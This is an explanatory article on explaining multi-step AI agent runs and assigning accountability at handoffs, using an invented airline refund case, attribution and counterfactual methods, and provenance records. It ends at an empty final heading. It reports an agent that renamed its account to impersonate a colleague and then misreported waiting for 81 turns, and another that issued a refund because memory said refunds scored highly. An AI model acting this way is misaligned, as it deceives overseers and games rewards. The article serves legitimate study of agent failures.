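# Explaining What Multi-Step AI Agents Do, and Who Answers for It When Work Changes Hands

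## Agents, handoffs and the three questions an explanation must answer

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, uses software tools and acts on the results to reach a goal. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process invoices. A run, or one complete attempt at a task, can contain dozens of actions, and several agents and people may each carry out part of it. When the result is wrong, the people affected want to know what happened, why it happened and who must answer for it. Research on explaining AI developed around models that turn one input into one output, such as a classifier that accepts or rejects a loan application, but a run has many inputs and outputs, most of which depend on earlier ones.

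### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the request and the results of any earlier steps, then chooses an action. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads next. The typical action is a tool call, a request in a fixed format to another program such as a database or a payment service. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this software the harness and uses "agent" only for the part that decides. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" for the model and harness together. The wider definition suits questions of responsibility better, because a fault in the harness can ruin a run even when the model chose well.

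Wang and colleagues write a run as a trajectory, an alternating sequence of states, actions and observations:

x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, x₂, and so on to the final state.

Here x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action, and o is what the agent observes as a result. The model never sees the full state. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) distinguishes the true state, which includes things like the contents of a database, from the history the model works from, to which each pass adds the latest action and observation. An agent can therefore have a complete history and still be wrong about the world. The execution trace is the stored record of messages, tool calls, results, errors and times. It is narrower than the history because it holds only what somebody arranged to store.

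In a released run described by Wang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The log of 201 events shows what the agent did, but it cannot show why the model renamed an account when it could have searched the staff directory.

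In that run, a single agent had the whole history. In a pipeline, several agents take parts of the task in turn, and each works from what the previous one passes on, often a summary. In a mixed chain, people also do some of the steps by approving, correcting or taking over the work. Papers use "agentic" differently. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reserves "agentic system" for coordinated groups of agents, while *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) also uses "agentic AI" for a single tool-using agent.

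### A constructed example: the $640 refund

The following case is invented. A customer asks an airline for a refund, and a mixed chain of agents and people handles the request in 12 steps. Seven of them are routine. The other five are these:

| Step | Party | What happens | Whom the people behind this step can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Intake agent | Retrieves a page that lists the fare as non-refundable, and notes the fare as refundable | The employee, who could have checked |
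| 7 | Intake agent, to payment agent | Passes on a summary that contains the note but not the page | Whoever designed the summary without a place for the page |
| 8 | Employee | Approves $640 from the summary | The team that runs the intake agent |
| 9 | Payment agent | Sends the money | The employee, who approved it |
| 11 | Checking agent | Confirms only that the record has the right format | Whoever asked for a format check and nothing more |

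In the notation above, the observation o₃ contains the right answer, but the state x₃ contains the wrong one. Every later step follows from x₃. The run passes its final check with no error message, but the airline has paid money it did not owe.

### Why length matters

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability 0.98, the chance that 20 steps all succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For the 12 steps of the refund, it is 78%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that, with per-step accuracy p, the chance of a faultless run falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The chance reaches 50% after about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and about 69 steps at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with even odds of no error.

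The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant, errors are independent and nobody repairs mistakes. Chen and colleagues treat it as a null model rather than a confirmed law, which seems right because results from real runs fall both above and below its predictions.

In the refund, steps 7 to 9 go wrong because step 3 did. Individually, they may still count as correct, because Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as a correct update from the previous state, whether or not that state was itself correct. They also gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, asked them to keep a running sum, and planted errors in the models' earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the later turns became. Larger models showed this effect too, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, largely avoided it. The effect may therefore be less of a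 concern for newer agents, but that helps little in the refund case, where the payment agent receives a false statement and has nothing to check it against.

Recovering from errors makes a long run more likely to survive. Wang and colleagues give an example in which, at every step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If each run with an error also has a 25% chance of repair per step, about six in ten survive. These rates are assumed, not measured, but the example shows how much survival depends on whether anybody notices the errors.

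The data do not yet settle how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete, and proposed that the risk is constant for every minute a human would need. He has since withdrawn that idea and argues in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that the risk falls as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length cannot decide the question. If every task carries a constant risk but some tasks are harder than others, the average looks like a falling risk. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, and Zhao uses them to find signs of a rising risk in one release of METR's data. That result rests on assumptions that cannot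 be checked against the data, and in the next release it depends on how METR obtained its human completion times.

Adding a checker does not restore independence either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of ten language models used as judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. Together, the ten supplied roughly as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the usual formula for equally correlated measurements, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlation among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, which are the ones a company is likely to combine.

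Something like the refund's third step also happens in real traces. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in 68 of them, evidence against the error appeared in the trajectory before the failure surfaced. In 41 of those, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on without changing course. A language model annotated the runs, with no human agreement figures to support its labels. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents use such evidence.

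### Why explanations of the parts do not add up

An investigator may have a map of the image regions that a perception module relied on, attention weights from the reasoning model and a log of tool calls. Zhu and colleagues point out that these come in different units, so the investigator has no common scale for judging whether bad perception or a bad choice of tool did more damage. An error can also affect later steps. In their example, a perception error at step t limits the reasoning at t+2, influences the choice of tool at t+4 and appears as a failure at t+7. An explanation of the action at t+7 may be accurate and still miss the cause. In live systems that serve many users at once, investigators must first work out which events belong to which request.

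They also argue against using SHAP to score an agent's modules. SHAP is a feature-attribution method, which means it scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. It does this by comparing results across combinations of parts, some present and some absent. But if an agent's perception module is removed, the planner has nothing to plan with, so most combinations of modules have no meaningful result. This objection leaves open whether attribution can help with the text that a model reads at a single step.

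The survey argues a position and reports no experiments. Its timing example is hypothetical, and its claim that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning and of messages between agents rests on two earlier papers rather than a count. The traces that Wang and colleagues annotated do support the claim about delay. In 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of failures, the median distance from the origin of an error to its visible symptom was 5.5 steps, and the longest was 126. Zhu and colleagues also argue that the behaviour of the whole system cannot be reduced to explanations of its components. This is harder to accept as stated, because the annotators could usually trace a failure to a particular step once they had the whole trajectory. The survey's proposal to judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures is more persuasive.

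### What happened, why, and who answers

An explanation of an outcome is an account of what produced it, in terms that a given person can use. It is faithful if it matches what actually produced the outcome, and merely plausible if it only sounds right. Raza and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand a model's internal mechanisms, and it chiefly serves developers and auditors. They define explainability as the capacity to give users a meaningful rationale after the fact.

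Bovens (2007), writing about European government in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. An airline that stores every step of the refund but never has to show the record to anyone has a sort of transparency but no accountability. The agents themselves are poor candidates for the role of actor because, as ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* observes, a system may occupy a role but cannot own the consequences attached to it.

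Johan Olsen, a political scientist quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, describes accountability as "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". These are three separate tasks, and each needs its own evidence.

*What happened* can be established from the record. The refund trace can show that the page listed the fare as non-refundable and that the agent noted that it was refundable.

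Explaining *why it happened* requires a causal claim. The intake agent may have misread the page, given more weight to something the customer wrote, or followed a badly worded instruction. The trace is consistent with all three. To choose between them, somebody has to change one thing, run the step again and see whether the note changes.

*Who must answer* depends on duties and authority as well as causes. The intake agent introduced the error but cannot answer for it. A manager who allowed payments to go out based on a summary may have to answer for the error, even without having handled this request. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware told ITPro, "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". Others would give more weight to what each person knew or could have prevented, and theories of how responsibility is shared among many people disagree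 on this.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) says that a person trusts a system to do a particular thing when she believes it can do that thing and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. Her trust is warranted only if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's ability would, at least in principle, change her trust. If the employee at step 8 trusted the summaries because they looked tidy, and they looked just as tidy when the intake agent read fare pages badly, then that trust was unwarranted, even when the summaries were right.

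### Three kinds of handoff

A handoff is a point where work passes from one agent or person to another. It usually involves delegation, which *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines as a transfer of authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that responsibility and accountability should pass along with authority, under clear roles and boundaries. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) distinguishes delegation from activation, such as starting a machine by pressing a button. Delegation normally carries an expectation that the receiver will accept or acknowledge the function. By that standard, step 7 of the refund looks more like activation, because the payment agent starts when text arrives.

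In a structured handoff, the sender uses a fixed format to state what it did, what evidence it relied on, and what remains open. The format makes gaps easier to spot, but whether it improves results still needs testing. A structured handoff becomes accountable when it is recorded and a named person or organisation accepts both the handoff and the duty to answer for what follows. They can accept handoffs in advance. For example, a payments manager could accept every summary that meets stated conditions.

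An unaccountable handoff usually lacks at least one of four things: evidence, stated doubts, clear authority and a named receiver who takes responsibility. The refund handoff lacks all four. The summary includes the word "refundable" but not the page it came from. It states no doubts, and the employee cannot tell from it whether anyone compared the note with the fare rules. Wang and colleagues warn of summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified". Authority is unclear because nobody wrote down whether the employee was approving the amount or the customer's right to a refund. No named receiver took responsibility for deciding whether the refund was due. Attaching the page at step 7 would have given the employee a fair chance of catching the error, but it would not have settled whose job it was to check.

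## What carries over from explaining single automated decisions

Suppose a bank turns down a loan applicant because its model estimates from her income and repayment record that she is unlikely to repay. LIME shows which facts mattered, SHAP estimates how much each one mattered, and a counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision. An investigator could in principle apply any of these methods to each step of an agent's run.

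### Scoring the parts of an input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single output of any model without access to its inner workings. The investigator divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of an image. She makes many copies of the input with random parts missing and runs the model on each copy. She then fits a weighted sum of a few parts to the results, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original. A part with a large positive weight pushed the model towards its output.

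In symbols, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g imitates the real model f near the input x, πₓ defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity.

The weights are valid only for inputs close to the one being explained, and even there a weighted sum may fit badly if the model's output depends on combinations of parts. The choice of parts also limits what the explanation can show. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, highlighting patches of the image can't show that reason.

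Within those limits, LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, so asking the same people the same questions twice may explain some of the change, though probably not all of it.

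Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which shares out the gap between a model's average output and its output in one case. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each feature receives its average effect over every order in which the model could learn the features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

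Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the expected output when the model knows only the features in S. With two features, both weights are ½. Suppose a loan model gives these estimates for an applicant with a low income and some missed payments (the figures are invented):

| What the model knows | Estimated chance of repayment |
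|---|---|
| Neither fact | 60% |
| Low income only | 40% |
| Missed payments only | 30% |
| Both facts | 20% |

Low income lowers the estimate by 20 points if added first and by 10 points if added second. Its SHAP value is the average, −15 points. Missed payments lower the estimate by 30 points if added first and by 20 points if added second, so their SHAP value is −25 points. The two values add up to −40 points, the full difference between 60% and 20%.

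Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of assigning additive scores to features has three properties: the scores account for the model's full output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the result depends on f(S), and most models cannot run with features missing. The usual shortcut fills the gaps with values from other cases, as if the features were independent. Features in a run depend on each other. In the refund example, the intake agent wrote its note after reading the fare page. Exact calculation also requires 2ⁿ combinations for n features, which is 4 for two features but 4,096 for the refund's 12 steps.

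### Asking what would have changed the outcome

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a form of explanation that shows the applicant how much more she would have to earn, which neither set of scores does. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to somebody with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. In general, the explanation gives the values of certain variables that led the model to return one score, and the different values that would have led it to return another if everything else had stayed the same.

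Ideally, the change should be as small as possible, but Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several alternatives because the applicant may be unable to make the smallest one. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and argued that people can do all of these without knowing the model's internal logic. A counterfactual of this kind also does not require knowledge of how the world works, since a statement about income can be true of the bank's model even if income has no effect on whether people repay.

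Holding everything else the same can mislead an investigator studying a multi-step run, because changing one step can change later ones. If the intake agent had written "non-refundable" at step 3, the summary would probably have changed, and so would the employee's decision. An investigator who changes the note but holds those later steps fixed will find that the airline still pays. To learn whether the airline would have kept its money, she has to repeat those steps with the changed note.

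### What people ask for

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. They rarely expect a complete list of causes and instead select one or two, with some bias. They also find causes more useful than probabilities. On this view, telling the airline that its agents misread 2% of fare pages would do little to explain the refund.

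*Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases being compared. Some philosophers doubt that explanation is always contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports Ruben's objection that traditional theories of explanation could deal with contrasts anyway.

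That dispute matters less for agents than the choice of foil, because different foils pick out different causes of the same refund:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the airline pay, and not refuse? | The intake agent noted the fare as refundable |
| Why did the employee approve the refund, and not query it? | The summary left out the fare page |
| Why did the final check pass, and not fail? | Somebody had asked only for a check of the format |

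All three answers are true. Whoever chooses the question can therefore influence which party looks responsible.

### Explaining plans and learned behaviour

Classical planners, which long predate language-model agents, search for a series of steps that reaches a goal, using a written model of what each action requires and changes. Explainable planning uses that model to answer contrastive questions, such as why the plan contains action A and not action B. The planner can search again with B forced into the plan, and the user can then compare the two plans or see which condition makes B impossible. If a planner had handled the refund under a rule that payment requires a refundable fare, an investigator could trace the payment directly to the step that marked the fare as refundable.

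In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to prefer in each situation. Many such programs estimate the total future reward for each action, so researchers can compare the estimates for the chosen action and the foil. They can also split each estimate by type of reward. For instance, a delivery robot may have taken the longer road because the expected collision penalties on the shorter one outweighed the time saved. This comparison explains the choice by its expected consequences, whereas a feature score shows only which part of the current input influenced the choice.

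*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) addresses questions about why one thing happened and not another by using structural causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. People ask the same kind of question about language-model agents, such as why an agent paid when it could have refused, or why it called one tool and not another. The methods for answering these questions carry over less easily, because most of these agents have no complete written model of their actions and no separate estimate of reward for each option. An investigator usually has to change something and run the agent again to get a comparison.

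### A comparison on agent runs

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared feature scores with an analysis of execution traces. They began with two models that sorted online job adverts into IT and non-IT, a task that suits feature scores. They measured how stable the ranking of features was under small changes to the input, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

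The abstract gives only the higher figure, although a language model is more like the neural network. Stability also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a method can return the same wrong ranking every time.

For the agents, they collected 50 runs of airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark TAU-bench and 33 runs of web-assistance tasks from another benchmark, AssistantBench. The airline agent used o4-mini and the web agent used GPT-4.1, both OpenAI models from 2025. They then used GPT-5 as a judge to read each trace, without access to the outcome, and flag violations of six requirements. The airline results are below. The final column comes from a later stage of the study.

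| Requirement | Failed runs with a flag | Successful runs with a flag | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions match the user's intent | 63% | 42% | 0.473 |
| Consistent state tracking | 53% | 19% | 0.422 |
| Correct use of tools | 32% | 45% | 0.415 |
| Good choice of tools | 26% | 29% | 0.122 |
| Awareness of and recovery from errors | 68% | 68% | 0.115 |
| Adherence to the plan | 21% | 13% | 0.090 |

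Inconsistent state tracking separates the failures from the successes most clearly. The agent's picture of the situation no longer matches the facts, as in the refund. Airline runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for those without it. The abstract describes this as a 49% reduction in the probability of success, which is the relative difference. The absolute difference is 36 percentage points. "Reduction" also suggests a causal effect, which a comparison of labels cannot establish.

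To compare this analysis with SHAP, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict success or failure from the six labels and applied SHAP to its predictions. They concluded that SHAP can show which problems tend to accompany failure across many runs, but that diagnosing a particular run requires the trace. They also cite earlier work on reinforcement learning that found SHAP of limited use for causal interpretation.

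Their experiment does not support a general conclusion about feature attribution for agents. It used SHAP to explain the regression's predictions, not an agent's choices. The regression received six yes-or-no labels for each run and no information about individual steps, so no method applied to it could have found the step where a run went wrong. Each label recorded whether the judge thought the agent had violated a particular type of requirement, and the study reports no comparison of these labels with human ones. A fairer test would score the text an agent had when it chose a particular action, in a case where the cause was already known.

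Even the SHAP ranking is easy to misread. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average. A label that applies to about half of the runs therefore gets a higher mean score than an equally weighted label that applies to nearly all runs or hardly any. The label for a mismatch with the user's intent ranks first in the table, but it may not have the largest weight, because the judge applied it to about half of the airline runs.

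The counts raise further doubts. The percentages of runs flagged for state tracking fit 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, and the other airline percentages fit the same totals, but the study's table of runs lists 22 failures and 28 successes. If 19 and 31 are right, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference in state tracking. That is modest evidence, especially since state tracking was one of six requirements compared.

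The web results are much weaker evidence, because only 2 of the 33 runs succeeded. The judge flagged a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither successful run, and Chaduvula and colleagues describe this type of failure as decisive. But if successful runs had the same 48% chance of being flagged, there would still be about a 27% chance that neither was. The stated accuracy of 17.39% does not match the counts, since 2 out of 33 is about 6%. Partial credit for incomplete answers might explain the difference.

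### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Chaduvula and colleagues also propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which keeps an explanation together with the material needed to check it. The packet has three parts:

- **Explanation:** a set of feature scores, for example, or an account that links an agent's reasoning to its tool calls.
- **Linked evidence and context:** the user's request, retrieved documents, tool arguments and results, and changes to the agent's memory or plan.
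- **Verification signals:** stability scores for a single prediction, or a judge's flags and the results of replaying an agent's run.

This is a sensible minimum, because a reader cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful. Chaduvula and colleagues used the packet to organise their analysis but did not test whether it helps anyone understand a run.

A packet's usefulness depends on how far back its evidence goes. A packet for step 9 of the refund might record that the payment agent paid because the summary listed the fare as refundable, include the summary as evidence, and show that a replay produces the same payment. All of this would be correct, but without the fare page, a reader would have no reason to suspect a mistake. The packet would have to trace the word "refundable" back to that page at step 3. It also has no required place for the name of the person who approved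 the payment, so it is better for explaining what happened and why than for identifying who must answer for it.

### Scoring the steps behind one action

Several papers from 2026 apply attribution to the choices of agents. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with an action an agent took and reveal the preceding run to the model one component at a time. A component is a single observation or action, such as a user's message or a tool result. If ψᵢ is the log-probability of the action after the first i components, component i receives the score ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁. A high score means the action became much more likely when that component appeared.

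The method then tests each sentence in the highest-scoring components by removing it to see whether the action becomes less likely, and by showing it to the model alone to see whether it is enough to prompt the action. In one example, a customer asked about a delayed shipment and the agent issued a refund. The method traced the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores. The run had produced no error message, so a search for explicit errors would have missed this cause.

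The top-ranked sentence matched one chosen by human annotators 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a method that only removes sentences. This evidence is thin because Qian and colleagues built only eight runs, all with one model, and the percentages are consistent with 15 and 13 matches out of 16. The annotators chose the sentences they thought most likely to have influenced the agent, so agreement with them shows that an explanation is plausible to people, not that it is faithful.

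A larger test gave much lower scores. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,351 runs from existing agent benchmarks and labelled one main cause for a chosen behaviour in each. They tried two methods of finding that cause. The incremental method reveals the run bit by bit, as Qian and colleagues do. The leave-one-out method removes one component from the full history and measures how much less likely the behaviour becomes. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

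| Behaviour | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Action that served the user's task | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 15% | 70% |
| All | 37% | 54% |

Neither method is consistently better, so an investigator would need a reason to choose one for a given case. Both also become less accurate the further the cause is from the action. For unsafe actions, the leave-one-out method ranked the labelled cause first in 85% of cases when that cause came immediately before the action, but in only 37% when anything came between them. One likely reason is that once an agent has copied a fact into its notes, deleting the original makes little difference.

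A language model helped produce the labels, and Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations. They mention human review in their introduction, but the validation procedure they describe relies on automatic checks and a language-model reviewer. Some apparent errors by the two methods may therefore be errors in the labels.

For the payment at step 9 of the refund, either method could at best point to the summary, because the payment agent never saw the fare page. The investigator would then have to explain the summary, and after that the note. If each of these three explanations had an 85% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, all three would be right about 61% of the time. Both methods also need the probability that the model assigns to a given piece of text, which providers of closed models often do not disclose.

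### Changing one step and running the rest again

Counterfactual explanation can be adapted to an agent's run by changing one step and letting later steps respond. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several methods that delete or replace one event, rerun the task from that point and compare the outcomes. One of them, CausalFlow, replaces a suspect step in a failed run with a workable alternative and checks whether the run then succeeds.

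*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) allows for the possibility that a language model will choose differently each time it runs. The investigator keeps everything before a given step unchanged, has the same model make the decision again, and lets the run continue to the end. She repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run. She can also force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or change the model.

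In the refund case, this could help separate the possible causes of the wrong note. Suppose the investigator has the intake agent read the fare page again 50 times. If it writes "non-refundable" 45 times, the original note was probably a rare error. If it writes "refundable" almost every time, something in the page, the customer's message or the instructions is causing the error, and she can change each in turn to find which one.

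Rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it, so an early step with no real influence can look important because a later decision came out differently. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a fresh decision still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome. That step is the last chance to avoid the failure, but the error may have begun earlier. If the payment agent sometimes refused the refund when it ran again, the rule could select step 9 even though the wrong note came from step 3.

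Shah tested the method on small artificial models with known causes. In one, a bad outcome required two steps to go wrong together. The Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step, and their sum was close to the correct total of 0.91. This confirms that the calculation works when the causes are known and simple, but not that it works on real agents. The demonstrations also used simulated tools, so actions could be repeated without real consequences, whereas an airline could not reasonably send another $640 payment each time an investigator needed a new sample.

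The same choice between Shapley values and removing one item at a time arises for an agent's modules. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) shows that Zhu and colleagues' objection, that most combinations of modules have no meaningful result, is too strong for modules an agent can do without. It reports results for all 32 combinations of five components in an agent with a small language model. On the HotpotQA question set, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177 and planning had one of −0.029, meaning that planning made the agent slightly less accurate on average.

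The objection has more force when components depend on each other. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) argues that Shapley values can understate the importance of a tool that works only with others. If a task needs all three of its tools, each receives a third of the credit, although the task would be impossible without any one of them. Leave-one-out scoring shows this, but it double-counts when two errors cause a failure only in combination, because correcting either would have prevented it. An engineer deciding whether to keep a tool needs to know what happens without it. Shares that add up to the whole are more useful for dividing up the causes of a failure, but they don't determine how much each party must answer for it.

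An investigator can restore an agent's history and have it choose again, but none of these methods can replay the employee's decision to approve the refund at step 8. She can show the same summary to other employees and count how many approve the refund, to learn whether the summary tends to mislead people. But to find out why this employee approved it, she has to rely on the record and the employee's own account.

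## Explaining a run from its execution record

An investigator can score or rerun a step of an agent's run only if someone arranged beforehand to store the information available to the agent at that step. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that companies have to design such a record into an agent from the start, because raw logs do not hold enough information to recover causes later.

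### What the record must hold

An investigator would need every item in the first column below to reconstruct the refund. For each item, the second column gives a question she could not answer without it.

| What to store | Question about the refund |
|---|---|
| Everything each model received, including its instructions | Did the customer's wording push the intake agent towards "refundable"? |
| Tool arguments and results | Did the agent look up the right fare, and what did the page contain? |
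| Changes to memory | Did the wrong note remain available in later runs? |
| Versions of the model, prompts and tools | Is the agent she is testing the one that ran that day? |
| Permissions | Could the payment agent have sent $640 without approval? |
| Handoffs, word for word | Did the summary include the fare page? |
| Human approvals, with what the person saw | Could the employee have opened the page from the approval screen? |
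| Times | Did the airline change the page after the agent read it? |

Zhu and colleagues point out that existing interpretability tools do not show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored. If the intake agent had saved "this type of fare is refundable" to memory at step 3, the mistake could have reappeared in another customer's run, and that run's trace would not contain the misread page.

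Companies can reasonably store less than this when little is at stake. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, sets out four tiers. At the lowest, companies keep almost no record of decisions, which suits low-stakes work where people check the results and a leak of stored data is the greater risk. At the next, they need only keep enough of the data, prompts, tool calls and outcomes to reconstruct "what happened", not "why it happened". The upper two tiers add reasoning that the model writes out before each tool call. Some providers hide their models' internal reasoning, and FINOS accepts that companies using those models cannot fully reach the top tier. Even when the reasoning is available, it is the model's own account and may not match what produced the action.

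The top tier also requires protection against tampering. FINOS distinguishes records that are hard to alter from records in which an outsider can detect an alteration. A hash chain is one way to achieve the second. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. The team that runs the intake agent could still recalculate the whole chain without being detected, unless it had already given some of the codes to someone else. A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

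### Provenance graphs

Provenance is the history of how something came to be. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes it as a graph that connects entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a web page or a file. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent, in this standard, is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, so the term covers the employee at step 8 as well as the software.

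| Link | Example from the refund |
|---|---|
| An activity used an entity | Step 3 used the fare page |
| An activity generated an entity | Step 3 generated the note |
| One entity derives from another | The summary derives from the note |
| An agent had a role in an activity | The employee had a role in the approval |
| One agent acted on behalf of another | The intake agent acted on behalf of the team that runs it |

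An investigator can use such a graph to follow the links from the $640 payment back through the approval, the summary and the note, to step 3 and the fare page. A Minimal Explanation Packet for the payment would need the same links.

Software can draw most of this graph automatically, but derivation links are harder to establish. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a log can show that step 3 used the fare page and generated the note, but not that the page influenced the note. The note contradicts the page, so the agent may have ignored the page. A derivation link added automatically there would be a causal claim without evidence.

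PROV also allows a link between two activities that leaves out the entity passing between them. If an engineer used such a link for convenience at the step 7 handoff, the graph would omit the summary, which is what an investigator most needs to see.

Hu and colleagues want provenance to do more. They argue that it should allow people to measure each party's causal contribution, trace responsibility to particular events, and intervene while a run is still in progress. They define the contribution of party p to a harm ω in a run τ as

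κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ],

where τ₋ₚ is the same run with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. They also want the record to preserve what each party knew, or should have known, at the time.

In an invented example, reruns of the refund end in a wrong payment 90% of the time. Adding the fare page to the summary reduces this to 20%, while having the employee look up the fare instead reduces it to 10%. Measured by κ, whoever designed the summary contributes 70 percentage points and the employee contributes 80. These add up to 150, more than the original 90, because κ double-counts in the same way as leave-one-out scoring.

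Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe κ directly. They instead tested early-warning monitors, which are easier to test. They converted traces from four agent benchmarks into uniform step records, with fields for the observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status. They then trained monitors to recognise when a run was within a fixed number of steps of failing. The monitors did better than both chance and a language model without special training.

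Hu and colleagues describe this as evidence of a causal signal, but a monitor can predict a failure without identifying its cause. On web tasks, one of the monitor's warning states corresponds to explicit error messages, which typically appeared about 80% of the way through a run. A much earlier mistake could easily have caused such a message. They also attribute a warning state for badly aimed search queries to a developer's failure to set limits on retrieval, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

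### Tracing standards

A provenance graph is only as good as the events it is built from. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, mainly through spans. A span describes one operation and its start and end times. Spans can nest, so a tool call can sit inside the agent run that made it. Nesting helps show which operation called which, while provenance links show where information came from.

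OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardizes the names of the fields used to record agent activity. Each record must include the operation and provider names. It must also include the agent's version and the requested model if they are available, while instructions and messages are opt-in. A company could therefore follow the conventions and record that the intake agent ran for four seconds and read 1,200 tokens, but keep none of the fare page's text. Privacy and storage costs are good reasons not to keep everything, but an investigator needs that text. The predefined operations include calling a model, invoking an agent and executing a tool, but not a person's approval, so the company would have to add its own operation name for step 8.

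These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* has moved to a separate repository, which TrueFoundry, a software vendor, describes as still in development. A company that keeps records for years should also store the version of the conventions it used, or later investigators may misread the fields.

### Why a replay may not repeat the run

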